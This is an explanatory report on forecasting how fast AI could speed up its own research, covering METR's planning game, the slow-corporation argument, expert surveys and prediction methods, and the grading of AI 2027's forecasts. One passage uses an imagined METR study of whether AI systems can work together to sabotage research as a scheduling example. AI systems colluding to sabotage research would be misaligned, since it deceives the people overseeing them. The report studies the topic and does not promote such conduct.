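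When trying an idea takes so little time, it makes sense for researchers to pursue their best three at once, but the projects become harder to track. The extra ideas are also likely to be worth less. If the best idea is worth 10 points, the second 5 and the third 3, a researcher who completes all three in the time one used to take works three times as fast but produces only 1.8 times as much value.

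Agents could do perhaps 200 human hours of work overnight, but only on suitable tasks, such as improving a well-defined score. Players had to plan their projects so that such a task was ready by evening.

Other delays were outside the players' control. Experiments, data collection from human participants, and feedback from colleagues or outside advisers took as long as before. When coding took weeks, some of this waiting could overlap with it, but with almost instant coding, the waiting makes up most of the project.

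Kwa illustrates this with an imagined METR study of whether AI systems can work together to sabotage research. The study takes 42 days, and the agents work for about eight hours of that, not counting time spent running the tests.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Designing the study | 2 |
| Getting provisional approval | 2 |
| Running tests, fine-tuning models, having contractors check results and waiting for access to an unreleased model, all in parallel | 10 |
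| Testing the unreleased model and reading the results | 4 |
| Writing | 2 |
| Internal review | 8 |
| Review by the AI company | 14 |

Approval and review take 24 of the 42 days. If the agents did their eight hours of work instantly, the project would be less than 1% shorter. They already set up the tests in three hours, a step that would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. Without that saving, the project would take about 56 days, so the saving makes the whole project only about 1.3 times as fast.

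Researchers can still get three times as much done if they run several projects at once. Kwa expects them to add projects until switching between them becomes too inefficient, and then to spend the spare time improving each one. Running projects in parallel helps less when each depends on the result of the one before. Five such projects would take 210 days, however many others the organisation ran at the same time.

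Tom Cunningham, a player and first author on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, thinks agents could ease some of these bottlenecks by predicting what people are waiting for. A draft report could come with an agent's best guess at colleagues' comments, survey answers or benchmark results. The researcher would revise the draft in response and ask for real feedback only when it was likely to be most informative. If a report normally needs three five-day rounds of review, and predicted comments replace two of them, review takes five days instead of 15. Kwa adds that researchers might start long experiments before they know whether they need them.

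The idea is more convincing for comments than for experiments. An agent that has read a colleague's past reviews could plausibly guess that she will ask for a clearer graph. But researchers run experiments largely because the results might surprise them, and they have to run the experiment to learn whether a prediction was wrong. The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, is still unsettled, and it depends partly on how far good predictions can replace experiments.

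Cunningham compares his role in the game to that of a professor who runs a laboratory. He says that many professors lack the time to follow detailed arguments, so their students have little incentive to check them, and the laboratory can publish superficial papers as a result. He worries less about this with agents because checking their work can take little effort.

### Reasons to distrust the estimate

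Checking an AI's research may take a lot of time. A reader of Kwa's account had let Claude Opus run experiments with only high-level feedback, and often found poor decisions that didn't show in the final results. By the time the reader was satisfied with an experiment, much of the time saved was gone.

Suppose checking the AI's attempt at a task takes a fifth as long as doing the task by hand, and the AI starts again whenever it fails. On 200-hour tasks, where half of all attempts fail, a researcher checks two attempts on average for each success. This takes two fifths as long as doing the task by hand, so the speed-up is at most 2.5. On 40-hour tasks, where 80% of attempts succeed, the speed-up is at most 4. A longer time horizon would then help less than the formula implies, because researchers would do better to give the AI shorter tasks.

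The players may also have been too optimistic. Developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged the effect of AI tools they had just used, and Kwa's players had to judge a tool that didn't exist. People who answered METR's survey in early 2026 expected much less improvement. On one question, they estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 2 in March 2026 and forecast that it would multiply it by 2.5 in March 2027, an increase of 25%. If time horizons double every four months, Kwa's formula gives an increase of about 125% over the same year. The survey respondents may simply have expected slower progress in AI, whereas the players had been told how capable their AI was.

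Kwa's rulings had some basis in evidence, because METR knows how long certain tasks have taken its staff. But the success rates applied only to clean tasks, and he had to guess how the AI would perform on everything else. If he overestimated the AI, the players had no way to find out. Giving the finished spreadsheet to several other game masters and comparing their rulings would be an easy check.

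METR doesn't develop frontier AI, so the result may not carry over to companies that do. A developer wouldn't need a 14-day review of its findings by another company, so it could finish the imagined project in 28 days. But its research may depend more on large training runs, which can take months.

Kwa suggested a version of the game about AI development, another with a 50-hour time horizon, and monthly sessions for different METR teams. As of November 2026, METR's *Notes*, where it publishes rough research updates, listed no later round of the game. The closest follow-up, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), used real AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster.

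This design should avoid the problem in METR's follow-up trial, where developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. But a fixed task doesn't involve choosing what to work on or waiting for other people, both of which mattered a great deal in the game.

### The slow corporation

Kwa's players still directed all the research themselves. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) uses a thought experiment to estimate the speed-up once AI does all the research. It compares three imaginary companies and measures their compute in Nvidia H100 chips.

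| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like today's median | Similar to today's mix | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years stand for one calendar year in which AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. All three companies have the same total compute, so they differ only in the labour they can apply to it.

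Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Cutting labour this much would therefore make progress at least ten times slower. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar change in the other direction, so he expects AutomatedCorp to make algorithmic progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times.

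The argument is aimed at people who think a shortage of compute would prevent a large speed-up. If compute is what limits progress, SlowCorp should do almost as well as NormalCorp. Anyone who finds that implausible has to explain why losing labour would hurt so much more than gaining it would help.

Greenblatt allows for one such reason, that extra people help less as a company grows, by treating the fiftyfold increase in staff as equivalent to the fivefold cut. That amounts to an exponent of 0.3 for the increase and 0.7 for the cut, since 50^0.3 and 5^0.7 are both slightly above 3.

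Another reason is that research may need both labour and compute, as wheat needs both land and water. A farm with a hundredth of the water would lose most of its crop, but one with 100 times more would gain little. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a company's labour and compute are in balance, with equal weight. Dividing labour by ten then makes research 5.5 times slower, but multiplying it by ten makes research only 1.8 times faster. So someone could agree that SlowCorp would do badly and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

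Greenblatt doubts that today's companies are at such a balance. Compute for AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, so he sees no narrow range in which both inputs matter. Companies also can't hire employees who are much faster or better than the ones they have. He imagines aliens who have the same chips as us but think 50 times more slowly. They could worry that faster researchers would achieve little, but they would be wrong if our speed helps us, and we might be in their position. This is a good reason not to assume that the balance lies exactly where we are, but it doesn't show that we are far from it.

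One reader objected that the number of experiments close to the size of the best models matters more than total compute. That number didn't grow ten-million-fold, because the models grew too. Whitfill and Wu's alternative estimate of σ rests on a similar idea. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models and run many experiments at close to full size. He guessed that this would mean using about 1,000 times less training compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal pace, the company would make up the loss in about two and a half months, but at three times the pace it would need almost a year and a half. The reader agreed that the strategy was plausible but doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2.

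Another reader pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and can't complete an ordinary training run in a week. It would fail partly because today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. If researchers had always been this scarce, companies would have automated more of the work and designed training runs that finish in a day. A SlowCorp from that world would do better, though the reader had no idea by how much. This weakens the estimate considerably, because part of the tenfold loss comes from the suddenness of the change, and AutomatedCorp gets no matching benefit.

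A third reader accepted the basic argument but leaned towards a factor of ten, because 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt answered that even with a severe penalty for working in parallel, having 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to about a fivefold increase in speed, and AutomatedCorp's researchers are also more capable and 50 times faster.

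Greenblatt accepts that progress might not keep accelerating after a 20-fold speed-up, because ideas could get harder to find fast enough to slow it down again. But if the company reached a speed-up of more than 20 before 2032 and nothing outside the company held it back, he finds it hard to see how it could make less than three years' worth of overall AI progress in the following year.

He also says that companies could test the symmetry assumption with experiments that vary the amount of labour. No company can build AutomatedCorp yet, but one could try a small version of SlowCorp by giving a team a fifth of the usual staff and the usual number of chips. The team would need several months to adapt before its progress was measured, or the result would include the same disruption from sudden change.

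## Surveys, expert panels and forecasting tournaments

Greenblatt's best guess is that a fully automated company would make algorithmic progress 20 times faster. Other well-informed people might say three times, or fifty. Expert elicitation combines many people's judgments, but the result depends on who gives them and exactly what the organisers ask.

### From a question to a probability

The organisers first decide whom to ask. People who train AI models know where recent progress came from, and economists know how slowly most companies adopt new technology. Superforecasters usually know less about AI, but they have forecast accurately in scored tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines a superforecaster as someone who either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research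 agency, or did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open.

The question then needs a definite answer, which requires a measure, a threshold, a deadline and a source that will settle it. One example is whether the highest ECI score that Epoch AI publishes will rise by at least 30 points during 2028, about twice the recent pace. "Will AI research take off by 2030?" has no definite answer because forecasters date the start of a takeoff differently.

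Participants give either a probability or the years by which they think the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. Organisers can reward accuracy with a scoring rule that gives participants the best expected score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is 20% can expect a score of 0.16 by saying 20%, 0.20 by saying 0%, and 0.25 by saying 50%.

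Participants learn useful information when they read one another's reasons before revising their answers, but they can also follow whoever sounds most confident.

Finally, the organisers combine the answers. Suppose five people put the chance of a takeoff by 2030 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5%, while the mean is 17.6% because the highest answer pulls it up. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 8%. The choice of rule can therefore change the forecast more than threefold, so organisers should choose the rule before they see the answers.

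### Ways to organise the answers

A one-off survey is cheap and can reach thousands of people, but the respondents don't interact. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, participants answer, read a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and answer again. They do this anonymously, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Delphi study in which two groups at MIT surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. They didn't agree much about priorities, even after several rounds. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was among the top three concerns of only 27% of them. The organisers' definition of catastrophe covered very different events, including more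 than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, devised a way to give more weight to experts who know how uncertain they are. The experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know, giving ranges that should each have a 90% chance of containing the truth. Suppose one expert's ranges contain nine of ten answers and another's contain only four. An expert whose ranges did have a 90% chance of being right would miss at least one answer about 65% of the time, but would miss six or more only about once in 7,000 attempts. Cooke's method weights experts roughly by how likely their misses would be if their ranges were well calibrated, with an extra reward for narrow ranges, so the overconfident expert would have almost no influence. Suitable test questions are hard to find for takeoff forecasts, because someone who is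 good at predicting next year's chip prices may be bad at predicting something unprecedented.

In a forecasting tournament, participants answer many questions over weeks or months, and the organisers reward accuracy. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%, since anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying. But the buyer's money is tied up until the contract settles. If savings earn 4% a year, a payment of $1 in 24 years is worth 39 cents today, so even an event certain to happen by 2050 could look unlikely.

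| Method | What participants learn from one another | How the answers become a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Nothing | Median or average |
| Delphi | Anonymous answers and reasons, over several rounds | Usually the median of the last round |
| Cooke's weights | Usually nothing | Average weighted by test results |
| Tournament | Depends on the design | Median, or an average that favours accurate forecasters |
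| Prediction market | The current price | The price itself |

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls "high-level machine intelligence". The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the combined forecast for that did not reach 50% until 2116.

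An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. One possible reason is that "every occupation" brings to mind particular jobs, such as surgeon or judge, that are easy to imagine being hard to automate. Citing only 2047, the date for tasks, leaves out the researchers' much later date for occupations. AI Impacts also left out the occupation answers when it calculated the headline date of its 2022 survey, and admitted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that this biased the result.

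AI Impacts also told respondents to assume that human science continues without major disruption. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance by 2047 on that assumption, but also a 30% chance that a war or other disaster disrupts science first. The overall probability could then be as low as 35%.

The fourth survey came out in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each round, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the dates.

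| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

In the fourth survey, the date for occupations was 2098, 56 years after the date for tasks. AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. Between 2023 and 2024, the date for tasks moved five years earlier and the date for occupations moved 18 years earlier. The surveys therefore support the direction of change better than any particular year. The researchers answered in December 2024, so their forecasts were 21 months old at publication and can't reflect events in 2025 or 2026.

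Wording doesn't always matter this much. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, respondents in 2023 considered four versions of a question about outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. This is some evidence that respondents weren't just reacting to the wording, although people with no firm view may also choose 5% because it is a small, round number.

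### Questions about an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts has also asked researchers about the feedback loop itself. The questionnaire presented an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, 29% of respondents thought the argument was probably correct, 21% thought it had about an even chance of being correct, and 50% thought it was probably wrong.

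The researchers also gave a median 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of machines being able to do every task, and an 80% chance that it would do so within 30 years. Most expected a large acceleration eventually but doubted that it would be quick.

For a takeoff forecast, though, the two years start very late. Machines that can do every task can do all AI research, so AI might have been speeding up its own development for years by then. Someone who expects a fast takeoff before that point could, without contradiction, give a low probability of a further dramatic increase after it.

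### A threefold acceleration by 2029

METR (2025) asked a more precise question in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight experts with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI progress. They estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

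To compare an old model with a new one, METR asks how much more compute developers would have needed to match the new model using algorithms from the old model's time, with about three months to adapt those algorithms. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it would have grown a millionfold. The same increase in two years would require thousandfold growth each year, which is three times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

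The two-year period must end before 2029, so a threefold acceleration would have to begin before 2027. If progress continued at its old pace until mid-2027, it would have to run at about 3.7 times that pace for the next 18 months to meet the definition.

The experts' median was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought improvements made after a model's main training were the part most likely to accelerate, and a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely.

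Participants also gave conditional forecasts, which apply only if AI first reaches a stated level on some test:

| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The gap between the groups shrinks from 12 to 2.5 percentage points, so METR concludes that seeing AI pass this test would resolve most of the disagreement. That makes the test worth building. Neither group would learn much from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

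The experts' median forecasts are odd, however. If they gave AI an even chance of passing the month-long test, an overall probability of 20% would require a 19.5% probability of acceleration if AI failed. AI's ability to do month-long research would then make almost no difference to whether it accelerates research. The experts may have thought AI was nearly certain to pass, in which case assuming that it passed would barely change their forecasts. Or the medians may be inconsistent because they can come from different people.

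The median is also sensitive to who was asked, because there were only eight experts. If their answers had been 2%, 5%, 8%, 15%, 25%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the median would have been 20%. Replacing the person who said 2% with someone who said 70% would have raised it to 32.5%. METR warns that participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions and describes the results as only suggestive.

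The experts and superforecasters agreed about acceleration but not about its consequences. For all four extreme events they considered, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Their written reasons partly explain it. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, but the superforecasters were divided on this and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects. Although METR had defined the acceleration carefully, the two groups were partly forecasting different scenarios.

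### What a median of 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month, the institute puts new questions to experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of AGI that LEAP panelists made in April and May 2026 under a demanding definition. The system must be commercially available, and running it can cost at most five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists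 will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

So 2050 isn't the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees, or agrees only after 2100. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall probabilities:

| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
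|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% around 2057. This date is approximate because it comes from multiplying medians of separate answers, but the condition clearly adds several years.

Comparing forecasters by their conditional dates can even put them in the wrong order. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving before 2100, with a conditional median of 2050, and another gives it a 20% chance, with a conditional median of 2035. The second forecaster's date sounds more alarming, but that forecaster gives AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 and at most a 20% chance by 2050, while the first gives it a 45% chance by 2050.

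The definition of AGI affects forecasts as much as the condition does. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers using a looser definition of AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small and the timing differs by several months, but much of the contrast with the 2050 forecast probably comes from the definition. In the same survey, 26% said that AI capable of improving itself with little human involvement already existed, while 35% thought it was three to 25 years away. Some of the researchers must be using the words differently to disagree this much about what already exists.

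LEAP's definition also makes its date a poor guide to when a takeoff begins. An AI that automated all of AI research but remained a mediocre lawyer or accountant would not meet the definition. Even after a system met it, the panel might take some time to agree that it had.

Panelists in the same survey also forecast METR's time horizon, and their answers can be checked for consistency. The longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, but didn't expect eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours is only about one and a quarter doublings, so each doubling would have to take more than two years. Experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, but more likely many of them didn't compare their two answers. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which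 implies a much smaller slowdown.

### When a percentage is not a probability

An early LEAP question shows how easily readers can misunderstand a forecast. The institute described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Panelists estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute originally reported this share of panelists as a 23% chance of the scenario happening.

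The share of experts expected to choose a scenario is not the same as the probability of that scenario. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, and would then answer 23% while giving the rapid scenario no chance. The institute changed its report after critics pointed this out.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) also objects that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so people who expected less progress had no suitable option. A supporter of the project replied that most of the abilities in the slow scenario were close to what AI could already do in 2025. A fourth option for less progress would have avoided the dispute.

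*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the institute's latest round, which covers catastrophes, cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. The AGI dates come from earlier rounds, so they predate METR's November report on Anthropic.

### Researchers on automating their own work

Interviews can uncover differences in meaning that a questionnaire misses, because the interviewer can ask people what they mean. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

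The researchers agreed that AI could eventually improve itself but disagreed about when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company staff may know something that academics don't, because they see unreleased models and internal data. But they also chose to work at companies that expect rapid progress, and many have a financial stake in it. The interviews can't separate these explanations. Comparing how accurately the two groups forecast events in the next year or two would help, since better information should lead to better forecasts.

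Many participants worried that companies would use AI to speed up research in secret. This would also weaken expert elicitation, because fewer experts would know how fast AI was progressing.

### Four months of debate

If people disagree because they know different things, debate should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to a joint post by Rose Hadshar and the institute, 169 people took part over four months, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast more accurately.

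The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then worked in teams with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. They could revise their forecasts along the way.

One question was how much more efficiently developers could train an image-recognition system by 2030, compared with a well-known system from 2012. Efficiency had already improved 44-fold in seven years. Some forecasters extended this trend and predicted an almost 10,000-fold improvement. Others argued that such rapid rates usually fall back towards normal, or that developers would care more about accuracy than efficiency. This exchange could help a team identify the assumption its members disagreed about, without establishing who was right.

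The institute found that the debate hardly narrowed the disagreement between experts and superforecasters. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the median expert gave a 16% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. Both groups had spent months with each other's arguments, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain much of the fourfold gap.

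The gap may reflect different starting points. World output has never grown by 15% in a year, so a forecaster who starts from history will give a low number and need strong evidence to raise it. A forecaster who starts from what AI might soon be able to do will see less reason to expect past growth rates to continue. Few events during a four-month tournament could show which approach was better. METR's pilot fits this explanation, because the groups moved closer together when they imagined a specific test result but remained far apart on what advanced AI would do to the world.

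Estimates of very small probabilities are also noisy. In the survey, the superforecasters gave a median of 3.75% for this kind of growth by 2070. During the main tournament, the same people had given a median of 2.75% for 2100, even though the later deadline should make the event more likely. They may have changed their minds in between, but few people can reliably tell a 2.75% chance from a 3.75% one.

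Reporting only the median forecast hides how much experts disagree. In 2025, LEAP experts estimated the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave about 81% or more, while another quarter gave about 30% or less.

### Who answers, and what they know

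People who choose to answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. AI Impacts sent its 2024 survey to 19,874 addresses and received replies from about 10%. If half of those who replied expect an event by some date, the share of all invited researchers who expect it could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Such extremes are very unlikely, but even a moderate difference between respondents and non-respondents could move the median by years.

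Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk. Before the event began, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI was about 50%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the organisers had changed the wording slightly and more than two years had passed, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are clearly not a typical sample.

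Researchers at leading AI companies are probably under-represented in AI Impacts' surveys, because those companies now publish less in the venues where it recruits participants. If company staff expect faster progress, as the interviews suggest, the surveys may give later dates than a representative sample would. Organisers could measure this sort of bias by offering a random group of non-respondents a much larger payment and comparing their answers with those of the original respondents.

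Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting. AI researchers rarely have to assign probabilities to future events and then check how often they were right. Superforecasters have had that practice, but mostly on questions about familiar kinds of events that are resolved within about a year. They tend to start from how often similar events have happened in the past, which works well for elections but badly for something that has never happened.

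Asking both experts and superforecasters at least shows where their different kinds of knowledge lead to different answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the two groups mostly agreed, and where they didn't, experts tended to predict more progress. But superforecasters gave the earlier dates in the 2026 forecasts of AGI and eight-hour tasks, so no fixed correction would turn one group's forecasts into the other's.

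LEAP also has the advantage of surveying the same people repeatedly, whereas in AI Impacts' surveys some of the change between rounds may come from different people answering. In 2025, 264 experts and superforecasters answered a LEAP question about AI's impact, and they answered it again nine months later. On a ten-point scale, the average expert's forecast rose by 0.20 and the average superforecaster's by 0.39.

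### Shared sources and distant deadlines

A hundred experts who have all read the same report don't provide a hundred independent opinions. If their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), the average of n forecasts is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

If the errors of 100 experts have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average is about as accurate as that of nine independent experts, or two if the correlation is 0.5. Adding more experts then helps very little, while asking people who rely on different evidence helps much more.

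Warnings from several experts can partly be one piece of evidence counted several times, as happened after METR's report on Anthropic. Within weeks, Kokotajlo, OpenAI board member Paul Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra had all issued severe warnings about the near future. They couldn't check the data that Anthropic had redacted, and Mother Jones notes that the people who worry most about such risks still form a small world.

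Good forecasters should all respond to an informative report, so shared evidence isn't a fault in itself. If Zvi is right that many forecasters had been late to react, their new forecasts could be more accurate than their old ones but no more independent.

Distant deadlines weaken the incentive to be accurate. Someone who gives a careless answer about 2070 will probably never face consequences, and someone who correctly predicts a catastrophe may not be able to collect a reward. To counter this, the persuasion tournament rewarded explanations that improved other people's forecasts, which the organisers could assess much sooner. Another approach is to have forecasters predict what a panel will believe at an earlier date, although this rewards them for guessing the panel's opinion even when the panel is wrong.

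METR's pilot suggests another approach, which is to find an early event that would change people's minds about a later one. AI might pass or fail a test of month-long research years before anyone can say how fast a takeoff was. If forecasters state in advance how much each result would change their view, organisers can later check whether it changes by that much. This works only if the early event is evidence about the later one. The superforecasters thought the month-long test was, but the experts' median moved by just half a percentage point.

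## How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters can so far score only predictions about intermediate developments, because no full takeoff has run its course. These developments include benchmark results, company revenues and, since November 2026, the first outside estimates of how much AI has sped up its own development.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to score than most scenarios because it gives numbers and dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. They combined these paces within each category, such as compute, and then across categories. Overall, events moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, with results from 58% to 66% depending on the kind of average.

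To turn a pace into a date, they stretch the time since the scenario's publication in April 2025 (2025.25 as a decimal):

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario's date − 2025.25) / pace

The scenario's takeoff begins at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would begin 1.75 / 0.65 ≈ 2.7 years after publication, in late 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which moved the forecast takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

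The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace, so counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred 65% because they consider compute less central than what AI can do with it. At 84%, the takeoff would begin in spring 2027.

The average also hides large differences between predictions:

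| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench score started at 72%, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Time horizons at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the mistaken graph on the scenario's website. The 1.04 figure is a fair test of the model, but the 0.66 figure better describes the forecast readers were given, because they had seen the graph.

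Uplift scored worst. After METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed developers down, the scenario's authors concluded that they had overestimated uplift at the starting point. In a reply to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explained that the low score mostly reflected this revision, not uplift's growth. For example, if the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.5 but it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.3, the increase would match the prediction. A grader who compares levels would still see no progress, because uplift would only have reached the scenario's starting level.

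By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the improvement may come from a change of method, because the new evaluation dropped older predictions, including the SWE-bench one that had missed badly. For example, if three categories score 20%, 80% and 90%, their mean is 63%, but dropping the lowest score raises it to 85%.

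The August grading also covered events. The scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well, but the mid-2026 section had not. As far as the authors could tell, China hadn't merged its AI projects into a national effort. They had been about right that Chinese models would be six months behind (the gap on the ECI was about seven months), but too optimistic about security at American companies. Their largest numerical error was in forecasting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, and they wondered whether they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

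People who grade their own forecasts can be lenient in many ways. The authors chose which predictions to count and how to average them, and they had to estimate quantities that companies don't publish, including uplift and the size of training runs. Vague wording left more room for leniency. One reader objected that they had predicted models would be "frequently" updated without specifying how often.

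Their record is better than this suggests. They published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction, reported embarrassing misses and chose the less flattering average in February. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, gave a similar picture. It found that nearly everything the scenario had timed for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and put reality one month behind. A one-month delay after only five months is a pace of about 83%, which is closer to the later 65% than "one month behind" sounds.

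### Experts and superforecasters

Other forecasters made errors in both directions in 2025. In a survey at the start of the year, participants predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would reach 88% by the end of December, but it reached 81%. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the same forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Someone who graded only one of these questions would conclude that the forecasters were too bullish or too cautious overall.

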